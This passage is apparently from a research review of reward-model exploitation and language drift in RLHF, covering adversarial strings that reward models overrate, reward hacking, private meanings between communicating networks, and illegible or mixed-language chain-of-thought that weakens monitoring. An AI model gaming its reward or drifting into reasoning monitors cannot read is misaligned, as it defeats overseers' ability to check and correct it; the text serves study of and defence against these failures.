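Christian and colleagues did search for short strings, of up to about 20 tokens, and the results looked very different. They used the two-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2 to score strings as answers to what the best thing ever is. The highest-scoring string they found, at 9.68, contains the words "authentic Love" and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" It is bad English, but a reader can tell what it is about. The lowest-scoring string they found, at −16.97, was a jumble of code fragments. Strings of code also scored low as answers to what the worst thing ever is.

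In that model, text with some meaning scored highest and code scored lowest, as expected if reward models penalize unnatural text. But Christian and colleagues note that many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical. One search began with a fluent sentence about the question being subjective and ended with a higher-scoring string, "Perception disqualified no universal best thing ever". The two teams used different reward models, search methods and string lengths, so their results don't show that length alone explains the contrast.

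### Why a low average says little about the highest score

Zhang and colleagues report that a reward model gave random strings an average score of −3.42 but gave some strings more than 40. Across prompts, the lowest-scoring of eight random strings averaged −4.16 and the highest averaged −2.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, this range implies a standard deviation of about 0.64. A score of +43.78 would then be 73 standard deviations above the average, and a random string would have about a 1 in 10¹¹⁷⁰ chance of reaching it.

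No one would ever see such a string by sampling. But the Llama model's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ strings of 2,048 tokens, so more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ of them would score at least that high. A curve fitted to a few hundred ordinary draws is unreliable for scores this extreme, and the true number could be much larger or smaller. The calculation shows only that every random string in a sample can score low even if an enormous number of other strings score high.

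The distribution of scores may have a longer upper tail than a bell curve. Starling's scores for Kwa and colleagues' random strings were slightly skewed towards high values, and the scores for one-word answers in Christian and colleagues' tests were also skewed upwards. In the three-billion-parameter model, "freedom" scored more than six standard deviations above the average token, while the lowest-scoring token was only about three below it.

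A search can find such strings because it doesn't have to wait for luck. Suppose each of n tokens independently adds or subtracts a points. In a random string most of these contributions cancel, but a search can choose the sign of every one:

standard deviation of random strings = a√n

highest score above the average = an

With 2,048 tokens and a at 0.0142 points, random strings have a standard deviation of 0.64, as in the estimate above. The best string scores 29 points above the average of −3.42, or about +26. That is higher than GPT-5's average, although no single token changes the score by more than about a hundredth of a point. The advantage of choosing over sampling grows with √n, so it is greatest for long texts. Real scores do not add up token by token, as the jump near full length shows, but other neural networks show the same contrast between chosen and random inputs.

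Researchers first studied the difference between searched and random inputs in networks that classify images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used search to produce images that people could not recognize but that networks labeled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Classifiers also tend to tolerate random noise but fail on much smaller changes chosen to fool them. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) calls this the "paradox of apparent stability" and argues that it arises when typical examples lie some distance from the boundary between two classes.

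Inputs can also be partly random and partly chosen. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives bounds on robustness in this intermediate case. The bounds depend on how many dimensions are open to choice and how sharply the classifier's boundary curves. Ordinary reinforcement learning is arguably intermediate too, because it is guided by the score but can only choose among texts the policy already writes.

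### Searches that begin with fluent text

Zhang and colleagues' searches began outside natural language, so they had no need to leave it. A search in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary RLHF because it began with a fluent chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The team, mostly at Nvidia, trained the chatbot to write answers that a target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. Four people then compared these answers with others, without knowing which method had produced which. The search counted as successful if the target model scored its answer higher but the people judged it worse.

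For comparison, the team ran ordinary reinforcement learning against the same reward models for 240 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. Each success rate in the table comes from about 50 comparisons, so it is uncertain by several percentage points.

| Reward model | Search | Ordinary overoptimization | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Answers that only repeat the prompt |
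| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Long answers with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Answers with no punctuation |

All three reward models were among the leading models on RewardBench, so a high rank and a large network did not prevent these failures. The search did not specifically target unnatural text, and only one of its three discoveries, the gibberish inside long answers, is clearly unlike human language. The other two are better examples of bad answers than of language drift, because a repeated prompt is useless but fluent, and many people leave out punctuation in text messages.

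Automated judges may be especially likely to miss gibberish inside a long answer. Meta's Llama 405B agreed with only 24% of the search's successes against the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 agreed with 71% and people with 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the same texts can also fool language-model judges. A team relying on one such judge to monitor training might therefore miss this kind of drift.

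The weaknesses were largely specific to each reward model. Texts that fooled one of the two Nemotron models did not fool the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. The method partly guarantees this, because it favors text that a second reward model scores low. The second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron in the searches against the Skywork model and the largest Nemotron model.

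Ordinary overoptimization did much less damage than the search. In a separate experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained small reward models on the choices of a gold reward model, which they also used to judge the results. Overoptimizing for three times the best number of training steps produced a successful example for only 7.6% of test prompts, while the search produced one for 100%. The overoptimized answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

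The search in that experiment depended heavily on the second reward model. Under a stricter test, the full method succeeded 93% of the time, but a version that gave no extra weight to the second model's low scores succeeded only 16% of the time. Ordinary RLHF does not reward a policy for writing text that another reward model would score low. The bad answers were close enough to fluent text for a chatbot to learn to write them, but it seldom did so when trained only to get a high score from the target model. Ordinary training ran for only 150 steps in this experiment and 240 in the main one, so the comparison doesn't show what a much longer run would do. The team also retrained reward models on the texts it had found.

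### A hotel review for every sentence

In an earlier case from machine translation, ordinary training did reach a text that a learned score overrated. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, took translation models already trained on human translations and trained them further to score higher on an automatic metric. The models learned from candidates they generated themselves, with no separate search for strange text. One metric they used was BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference. Pang and colleagues had found that BLEURT rewards repetition.

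The English-to-German translation model began writing a hotel review, whatever the original sentence was about. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff, and is nearly fluent apart from the word *hilfehilfsbereit*, a stuttered version of the German for "helpful". Of 3,003 test sentences, 689 got exactly this translation and another 386 got a version with one different capital letter. The review scored 0.83 on BLEURT when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 when the reference was just the letter "a". During training, the BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words, fell to zero.

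Training a German-to-English translation model on BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's probabilities, produced text less like human writing. The model often repeated the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data, which contained many similar reviews. BLEURT's own training data also came from translation corpora. The main obstacle to a fluent model producing a high-scoring string is the string's low probability, but the translation model already found this overrated review easy to produce. After 163,000 steps of learning from human translations, the model needed only 5,750 more to reach its highest BLEURT score.

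Models trained with BLEURT to translate into English did not collapse, and two other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE, caused no collapse in any of the six language directions. Mixing in the original training objective, which rewards a close match to human translations, also prevented the collapse. Combining BLEURT with a second metric had the same effect, and nearly all the test translations were again different from one another.

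BLEURT was trained on ratings but also takes a reference translation as input, so it differs from the reward models used for chatbots. The experiment still shows that small changes to a competent model can lead it to produce a text that a learned metric overrates for almost any input. However, the text the model produced was a hotel review or a repeated word, and it did not have to go through a long stretch of improbable text to reach either.

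### Whether ordinary training would reach the gibberish

Gibberish that a reward model overrates matters most to a method that considers every possible text. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about an agent that grades all available plans and picks the one with the highest grade, because those plans include ones that fool the grader. The policy that maximizes reward without a KL penalty has the same problem, but a real training run only compares texts that the policy has written.

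*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, rates the incentive to exploit a reward model in RLHF as high, since a high score is the training objective, but the ability to do so as medium. The adversary might be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights).

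Zhang and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but they don't test whether training could lead a fluent policy to exploit it. Their paper reports no run that started from ordinary prose. On the Llama model, gibberish from the beginning of the second search scored about 36 points below GPT-5's answers, so training would push a policy that already wrote good answers away from such text.

The KL penalty would add a further obstacle. Suppose a 2,048-token string scores 26.3 points above ordinary answers, and each token has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference model. The string's log-probability is then about −23,600 nats, so it could dominate the best policy's output only if

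β < 26.3 / 23,600 ≈ 0.0011

But the strings are repetitive, and language models predict repetition well. If the average probability were 1 in 10 instead, the threshold would be about 0.0056, slightly above the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used. Both probabilities are invented, so the calculation only shows how much the threshold depends on how predictable the strings are to the reference model.

A policy could drift more easily into gibberish inside a long answer, because most of the answer would stay fluent, provided that each small addition of gibberish raised the score. Bukharin and colleagues show that the 70-billion-parameter reward model gives some answers of this kind high scores. They don't report how the score changes as the gibberish grows from a word to a paragraph, and a policy would respond to those changes.

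A fluent policy can drift very far from normal text when every small addition does raise the reward. Kwa and colleagues added an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to an ordinary reward model's score. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the total using PPO, with a KL penalty that adjusted itself towards a target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the policy wrote the word repeatedly and earned rewards above a billion. No reward model would contain an error that simple, but the run shows that neither a fluent start nor a KL penalty is enough to prevent nonsense when the reward rises at every step towards it.

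The strings from Zhang and colleagues' first search don't seem to lie on such a path. The first 1,792 tokens of these strings score about 10 points below GPT-5's average, so a policy that copied the pattern in an answer of normal length would lose reward. It would have to write nearly 2,000 tokens of gibberish before the score recovered.

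## What happens to text that no reward model reads

If reward models keep text close to human language, text should drift further when the reward doesn't depend on how the text reads. Researchers can check this by rewarding a model only for success at a task, such as a correct translation or sum, and reading what it writes while working. Drift in such runs would suggest that something in ordinary preference training limits it. That could be the reward model, but it could also be the KL penalty, which many task-reward runs omit because developers found that it slowed improvement.

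### Translation and picture games

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game from two small translation models. A sender turned a French sentence into English, and a receiver turned that English into German. The sender's reward was the log-probability that the receiver gave to the correct German sentence, so nothing scored the English itself. Both models had learned to translate from transcripts of talks before they played the game on 30,000 picture captions. The table gives BLEU scores for both languages.

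| Sender's reward | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Correct German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Correct German, likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Correct German, likely English, match with the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Rewarding success alone cut the English score by more than half. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table", yet the receiver correctly wrote the German for "man". In one run the sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although no training example linked the two words. The drift added little to the German score, which still reached 22.4 when Lee and colleagues froze the sender and trained only the receiver.

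To keep the English natural, the team added the log-probability of the message under a separate language model to the reward. This mostly restored the grammar. The sender reproduced 55% of the infinitive markers ("to") in the human translations, up from 22%, and 72% of the articles and similar words, up from 57%. But its recall of nouns and of verbs rose by only one percentage point, and its recall of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Matching the message to the picture helped with these content words.

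The language model never saw the French sentence, so a fluent message about something else could score just as well. The KL penalty used in RLHF is better in this respect, because the reference model reads the prompt and would usually find an unrelated answer improbable. Rewarding likelihood also differs from a KL penalty in its effect on variety. If q is the language model, π the sender and H(π) the sender's entropy, then

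E[ log q ] = −KL(π ‖ q) − H(π)

so the added term penalizes distance from q but also penalizes variety. The sender did come to overuse common tokens, especially quotation marks, even though its training included a separate entropy bonus.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied a similar game with pictures. A speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right scene. The speaker started as a captioning model, and people who read its captions picked the right scene 78% of the time. It was then trained, without a KL penalty, to succeed with a listener that was learning alongside it. After this training, it wrote captions such as "it is camping camping". The average log-probability of a caption under a language model fell from about −9 to −442, and people's success fell to 62%, where guessing would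 give 50%. With a KL penalty, the captions were mostly grammatical, but people still succeeded only 69% of the time.

Meaning could also drift while the grammar stayed correct. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. In another experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. When training also adjusted both players' image networks, the listener picked the right picture 96% of the time, while people did so 88% of the time. The listener even picked correctly when the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The two networks had developed a private meaning for an ordinary English sentence, which no measure of fluency could detect.

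The team also trained speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and stayed fixed. This listener is the game's closest equivalent to a learned reward model, because it scores messages according to how people use words. For the speaker with a KL penalty, people's success rose from 69% to 75%, still below the original captioning model. For another speaker, which learned captioning and the game together, people's success fell from 71% to 68%. The fixed listener therefore helped in some cases but did not reliably prevent drift.

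Rewarding success does not always make language drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used a toy game in which a message names an object's five properties. The sender began with about 65% of its words correct, and training for success alone increased that percentage. The players may have found correct words easiest to agree on because both had already learned some of them. The team got better results by repeatedly training a copy of the sender on the task, then training the original to imitate the copy for a limited number of steps. This process favors regular language over one-off inventions.

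### What the theorems on drift prove

Modern reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. Sullivan and Koller analyze this case with their measure of drift:

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here P gives the probability that people would write a particular chain of reasoning and answer to prompt x, and E averages over prompts. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They prove three theorems:

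- With this reward, a policy can drift without limit while its average reward never falls.
- If a model instead learns from worked examples, its drift has a finite upper limit, provided that it never fits the examples worse than it did at the start.
- For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward.

The proof of unlimited drift mixes the starting policy π₀ with a policy π* that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer:

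πₙ = π₀ / (n + 1) + π* n / (n + 1)

As n grows, accuracy rises and every text except the gibberish becomes n + 1 times less likely, so drift increases by about log(n + 1). At n = 999, the policy produces the gibberish at least 99.9% of the time, and its drift is roughly 6.9 nats higher than the starting policy's.

This shows that the reward permits such a policy, but not that training would find it. Under the theorem's definition, any sequence of policies is a training run if the reward never falls, even a single jump from fluent prose to gibberish. Real training learns from the policy's own samples, and a reward that ignores the reasoning does not particularly push the policy towards gibberish. Sullivan and Koller agree that the reward allows drift but does not cause it.

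Their measure also counts collapse to a single output as drift, so it barely distinguishes this gibberish from one excellent solution in plain English. If π* always wrote that solution instead, the drift would still increase by about 6.9 nats at n = 999.

This matters most for the claimed trade-off between drift and reward. The policy with the highest reward gives all its probability to one final answer, while people sometimes give others, so its drift is infinite even if every sentence is perfect English. Near-perfect accuracy can cost very little, though. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise give the same wrong answer. A policy that is correct 99.9% of the time, and reasons towards each answer as people do, has a drift of

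0.9 log(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.37 nats

Sullivan and Koller have not tested the trade-off experimentally, and they acknowledge that they haven't established how steep it is. They argue that on very hard problems most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so a successful policy must either reason differently or attach correct answers to reasoning that doesn't support them. But a policy could also learn to write what the few people who solve the problem would write. That text would count as heavy drift, although any mathematician could read it. And in the translation game, a reward for likely English improved the German as well.

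The limit for worked examples is finite, but it could be enormous for a narrow set of examples. It depends on the largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often that text appears in the distribution behind the examples.

None of the theorems covers a learned reward model. If a reward model reads the reasoning and scores gibberish low, mixing in gibberish lowers the reward and the proof fails. If some gibberish scores at least as high as the policy's average answer, the same construction still works. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found such strings for two leading reward models, so in theory a reward model doesn't necessarily rule out unlimited drift. As with the correctness reward, this doesn't show whether training would ever reach such strings.

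### Drift on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a task, training only needs to make its existing solutions more common. Otherwise, the model has to learn new behavior, and it may pick up new ways of writing along the way.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with three small models trained only on text prediction. They then trained each model either by reinforcement learning on correct answers or on human-written solutions, with five runs of each kind. To measure legibility, they cut each solution off at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the answer it would reach, without seeing the problem. In the table, a negative gap means the solutions from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

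| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems where the untrained model gave the right answer first or last | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after training on human solutions | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

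The pattern fits the hypothesis. Qwen could already solve many of the problems but kept writing after it had answered, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Its solutions stayed as legible as those of the models trained on human solutions. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their solutions became harder to follow. For these two models, separate runs also had more trouble following each other's solutions after reinforcement learning than after training on human solutions, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

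The comparison covers one dataset and only one model that already knew the task, so other differences between Qwen and the rest could explain the result. It may also overstate the drift, because training on human-written solutions could make a model easier to follow than it was originally. The guessing test measures more than how natural the language is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses a similar method to find out how much a weak model gains from a strong model's reasoning. A solution in plain English can do badly on such a test if it skips steps or leaves the key step to the end.

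The published solutions are all recognizable English, though many are wordy or slightly off. One has "2 - 25 = 23" instead of "25 - 2 = 23". Sullivan and Koller note that these oddities are far milder than those in some reasoning from larger models. They reproduce a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

### Mixed languages and illegible reasoning in larger models

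Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a correctness reward at a much larger scale. They rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags, but not for making its reasoning readable. Its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

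The run had a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps that makes 26 periods, so by the formula for reference resets, the best policy at the end would match that of a single penalty with a coefficient of about 0.00004.

Guo and colleagues think the language mixing may have arisen because the base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text. If so, the policy combined two languages it already wrote fluently rather than inventing a new one. That is the kind of drift to expect if training can lead only to text that the policy already has some chance of writing.

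For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They tested its effect on a seven-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, this model increasingly mixed languages during training, even though it had already learned from readable reasoning. The reward kept its language consistent. Performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

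Sullivan and Koller cite this loss as support for their trade-off, but a slight drop on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence. Almost any extra reward term can lower performance on the main task. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, higher than R1-Zero, but 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad where R1-Zero scored 88.1%, and the two models differ in much more than this reward. The reward is also a crude rule, under which a string of random English words would get full marks. It was still enough to stop the mixing, so this kind of drift seems easy to prevent once part of the reward depends on it.

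According to Sullivan and Koller, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (Jose, 2025) found nonsensical stretches within otherwise valid reasoning from leading models. The models performed considerably worse when these stretches were removed, which suggests that the stretches are useful to the model even though people can't read them. But the benefit may not come from the words themselves, because each extra token gives a network more computation before it answers, so deleting any text could hurt. Sullivan and Koller tested this in their own small models by replacing each solution with one of similar length for a different problem. The original answer became much less likely, so the content did matter in those models.

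Illegible reasoning was rare in a broader test at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the hidden reasoning that five models produced on difficult problems, on a scale from 0 (gibberish or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow). Average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and no chain of reasoning scored below 2. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2%, although it occasionally switched to Chinese.

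The two findings are compatible if strange passages are short or mostly appear when a model is struggling. Emmons and colleagues rated only reasoning that led to a correct answer, because a confused model may write badly for reasons unrelated to transparency. Their rater was a language model, which may be able to follow text that a person could not.

Developers' reports from late 2026 are mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models but its reasoning was still legible. Monitoring can become harder without drift in language, for example if a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers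 report a separate score for readability.

### Whether final answers drift less than hidden reasoning

DeepSeek-R1's final stage of training came close to a direct comparison between text that a reward model reads and text that it doesn't. The reward model for helpfulness read only the final summary that a user would see, because Guo and colleagues wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A safety model read both parts, but it was trained to separate safe from unsafe answers, which was unlikely to make it penalize odd prose. If reward models keep text natural, the summaries should have stayed more readable than the reasoning.

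Even a clear difference of that kind would be hard to interpret. Summaries are shorter than the reasoning, so their language has less room to drift. Models have also seen far more human-written answers than human-written reasoning, and a person's private notes on a hard problem may be no easier to read than a model's. The same weights produce both parts, so rewarding clear summaries could also make the reasoning clearer, which would hide some of the reward's effect. The preference rewards applied only during the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

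Text that reward models do read can also drift. The "Claudish" style that Sullivan and Koller describe irritates users because it appears in text written for them. This drift is much milder than in the worst hidden reasoning, but preference training evidently didn't remove it.

Better evidence comes from training a model to write the same kind of text with and without a learned model reading it. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school arithmetic problems can make its solutions less legible. They then trained small networks, called verifiers, to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded the main model for correct solutions that the verifiers accepted. They also trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions so that the verifiers could practice spotting errors. As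 training went on, people working under time pressure checked the main model's solutions more accurately.

When a learned model reads the text as part of computing the reward, training can make the text easier for people to follow. But the trained model also solves fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone, an effect that Kim and Lee (2026) call the legibility tax in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They propose leaving the solver as it is and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check.

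An ordinary reward model might not have the same benefit, because it is trained on which answers people prefer, not on whether a reader can check the steps. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models parts of 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often this led them to the correct answer. The most accurate of the 12, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ranked second to last by this measure. Scores from open reward models did not track how much the reasoning helped the weak models, so adding such a score to the reward might do little to make reasoning easier to follow.

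## Whether reward models can be trained to reject unnatural text

A reward model may overrate some gibberish because its training data contained none, or because any network fitted to a finite set of comparisons will overrate some text. In the first case, developers should be able to fix the error by adding examples of bad text. In the second, each fix should last only until training against the reward model or a search finds other text that it overrates.

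A reward model is good enough to keep a policy fluent if it correctly scores the few million texts the policy generates during a training run, even if a search could still find unnatural text that it scores too highly.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

The most direct fix is to keep collecting human labels on the policy's newest outputs. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained this way with policies whose reward model used the same number of labels, all collected on the original model's text before training began. With 60,000 labels, people preferred the summaries from the policy with fresh labels 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. On the style tasks, which used 5,000 labels, fresh labels made no clear difference. People preferred the resulting text 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for vivid description.

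The team suggests that the style tasks may need very little data. The result could also be explained by the KL penalty, which kept the style policies close to the original model (about 10 nats away for cheerfulness and 6 for description), so they wrote little that the original labels didn't cover. The summary policies changed their behavior much more. The policy trained with fresh labels to summarize news articles copied 98% of its sentences whole from the article.

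Fresh labels can only teach a reward model to reject gibberish if labelers compare it with something better. Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labelers two texts from the original model beside two from the current policy. They did this to measure progress, but they also added the answers to the training data, so any nonsense from the current policy would have lost to fluent text. Their schedule was less suited to catching late drift, because they collected three quarters of the labels gathered during training in the first half of the run and only 1% in the last tenth.

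The labels also carried the labelers' shortcuts into training. Labelers preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, probably because copying is quick to check and usually keeps a summary accurate. Ziegler and colleagues recommend collecting labels in batches, because they found such habits hard to catch while labels fed straight into training, and a bug in any part of the system stopped the whole run. Even a hurried labeler would notice a page of code fragments, so these problems matter more for summary quality than for rejecting gibberish. But all these runs used a KL penalty, so they don't show whether fresh labels alone would keep text natural.

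### Answers to the wrong prompt

Developers can also add bad answers to the training data without paying anyone to judge them. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) paired answers that people had written or chosen for one prompt with a different prompt. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, even a poor recipe should beat a good essay about Napoleon, and two essays about Napoleon should tie.

The ties discourage a reward model from giving points for habits that have nothing to do with the prompt. Liu and colleagues used a model that reads two answers and estimates the probability that the first is better, and they set the target for a tie at 0.5. For a model that scores each answer separately, the same target would give the loss

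−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where d is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If bold type adds two points whatever the prompt, a tied pair that differs only in bold type has a loss of 1.13, so training shrinks the bonus.

The team expanded 700,000 preference pairs to 2.4 million examples, leaving out added pairs that an ordinary reward model already judged well. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain was largest on difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In another test, the team put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. An ordinary reward model tended to pick new answers that began with the phrase, but the one trained on mismatched answers did so less often.

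All the added answers are fluent, so they train the reward model to judge relevance rather than fluency. That could still help, because most gibberish is irrelevant to any prompt. The method should catch text like the hotel review that a translation model wrote for hundreds of different sentences. It would be less useful against an answer that repeats the prompt, because that answer stays on topic, or against gibberish that includes a few of the prompt's words. Liu and colleagues prove that their added pairs remove the influence of features unrelated to the prompt, but the proof covers only features of the answers in the dataset. If none of those answers contains a page of code fragments, the data don't determine how the reward model would score one.

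### Damaged copies of real answers

Training on damaged text comes closer to the problem. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made small changes to answers in the training data and added a penalty to the reward model's loss:

w · max( 0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y) )²

Here y is the original answer, y′ is the damaged copy, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The changes included misplaced letters and words, token swaps chosen to raise the score, and unrelated sentences inserted into the answer. The team also trained on slightly altered versions of the network's numerical representation of each token.

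The penalty is zero unless the damaged copy scores higher than the original, so a reward model that gives both the same score incurs no penalty. During reinforcement learning, such a model would remove the incentive to drift towards damaged text, but it wouldn't push a policy back towards clean text once it had drifted.

Tamber and colleagues tested a three-billion-parameter reward model on 300 rejected answers that it had correctly scored below the preferred ones. They used a search to edit each rejected answer up to 512 times, aiming to raise its score above the preferred answer's. In a separate test, they inserted random sentences into good answers and counted how often the score rose.

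| Change | Success against ordinary reward model | Success after combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and word edits, selected by search | 93% | 63% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95% | 65% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% |
| Random sentence inserted, no search | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The last row supports the view that reward models penalize unnatural text, at least when the text hasn't been optimized to raise the score. Even in reward models without special training, inserting a stray sentence into a good answer rarely raised the score. Edits found by search raised it far more often, and the same was true of gibberish made of whole strings.

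The other rows suggest that missing data is only part of the problem. Training made the first two searches fail on more than a third of the answers, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed (63.3% to 62.9%). Plausible word swaps still worked almost every time, though the average number of edits rose from 49 to 83. Protection against one kind of change carried over unevenly to others. The success rates don't measure how readable the edited answers were, so some of the successful ones may have been closer to ordinary bad writing than to gibberish.

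The repaired reward models helped in reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter policies with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained with the repaired reward model stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with the ordinary one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also preferred their answers by a modest margin, about 46% to 43% at the smaller penalty and 46% to 39% at the larger one, with the rest ties. The team did not compare the reward models without a KL penalty.

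### Retraining on texts that a search has found

Bukharin and colleagues used the reward model's errors as training data. They paired each text their search had found with a better-than-average answer from the starting chatbot and marked the found text as rejected. The search found bad text so reliably that they didn't ask people to label the pairs. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

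Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting chatbot for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. They also trained more stably than policies whose reward model had learned from mismatched answers. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed most of the benefit. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

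Since about 1,000 pairs per round made such a difference, a good part of the weakness seems to lie in the data. But adding many more pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the found texts are too alike and that the reward model overfits to them. In a version of the experiment with a gold reward model as judge, the policies' peak quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality fell much less as training continued.

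The search found no more errors after two rounds, but a different search might have. The method also relies on a second reward model to recognize bad text, so it can miss text that both models overrate. Gibberish inside long answers had fooled a 70-billion-parameter reward model, but the team retrained only eight-billion-parameter ones. The larger model was also one of the judges of the new policies, so it might have missed the same kind of gibberish in their answers.

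A cheaper search deliberately leaves gibberish out. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) build bad answers one token at a time, choosing at each step the token that maximizes

r(x, y) + α log π(next token)

where y is the answer so far and π is a language model trained to prefer bad answers. The second term keeps the text fluent, because the search can become incoherent if it follows the score alone. Pathmanathan and Huang also search for good answers that score too low. They vary only 5% of the training pairs and add the errors they find to the data. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy when another model padded answers or capitalized, repeated or misspelled harmful words. Misspelling and repetition are forms of drift, so the result is relevant, but the fluency term rules out the examples that would teach a reward model most about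 gibberish.

### Disagreement between reward models

A developer can also leave a reward model's errors in place and try to detect the text on which it is unreliable. One way is to train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They should agree about ordinary answers, while their scores for strange text may depend on chance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine such scores:

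lowest score = min r₁, …, rₖ

adjusted average = mean of the scores − λ × their variance

Taking the lowest score from several reward models helps against gibberish when the models disagree about it, but not when they all extend the same preference too far. Suppose the comparisons used for training leave the weight on fluency to chance, so that five reward models give it anything from −0.2 to +0.2 points per unit. A text 40 units less fluent than usual then gains 8 points from one model and loses 8 from another, and taking the lowest score penalizes it. But suppose all five models have also learned from the comparisons to give each cheerful word between 0.9 and 1.1 points. If "happy" written 24 times is 40 units less fluent than usual, it still gets at least 13.6 points from every model, while a story with three cheerful words gets about three.

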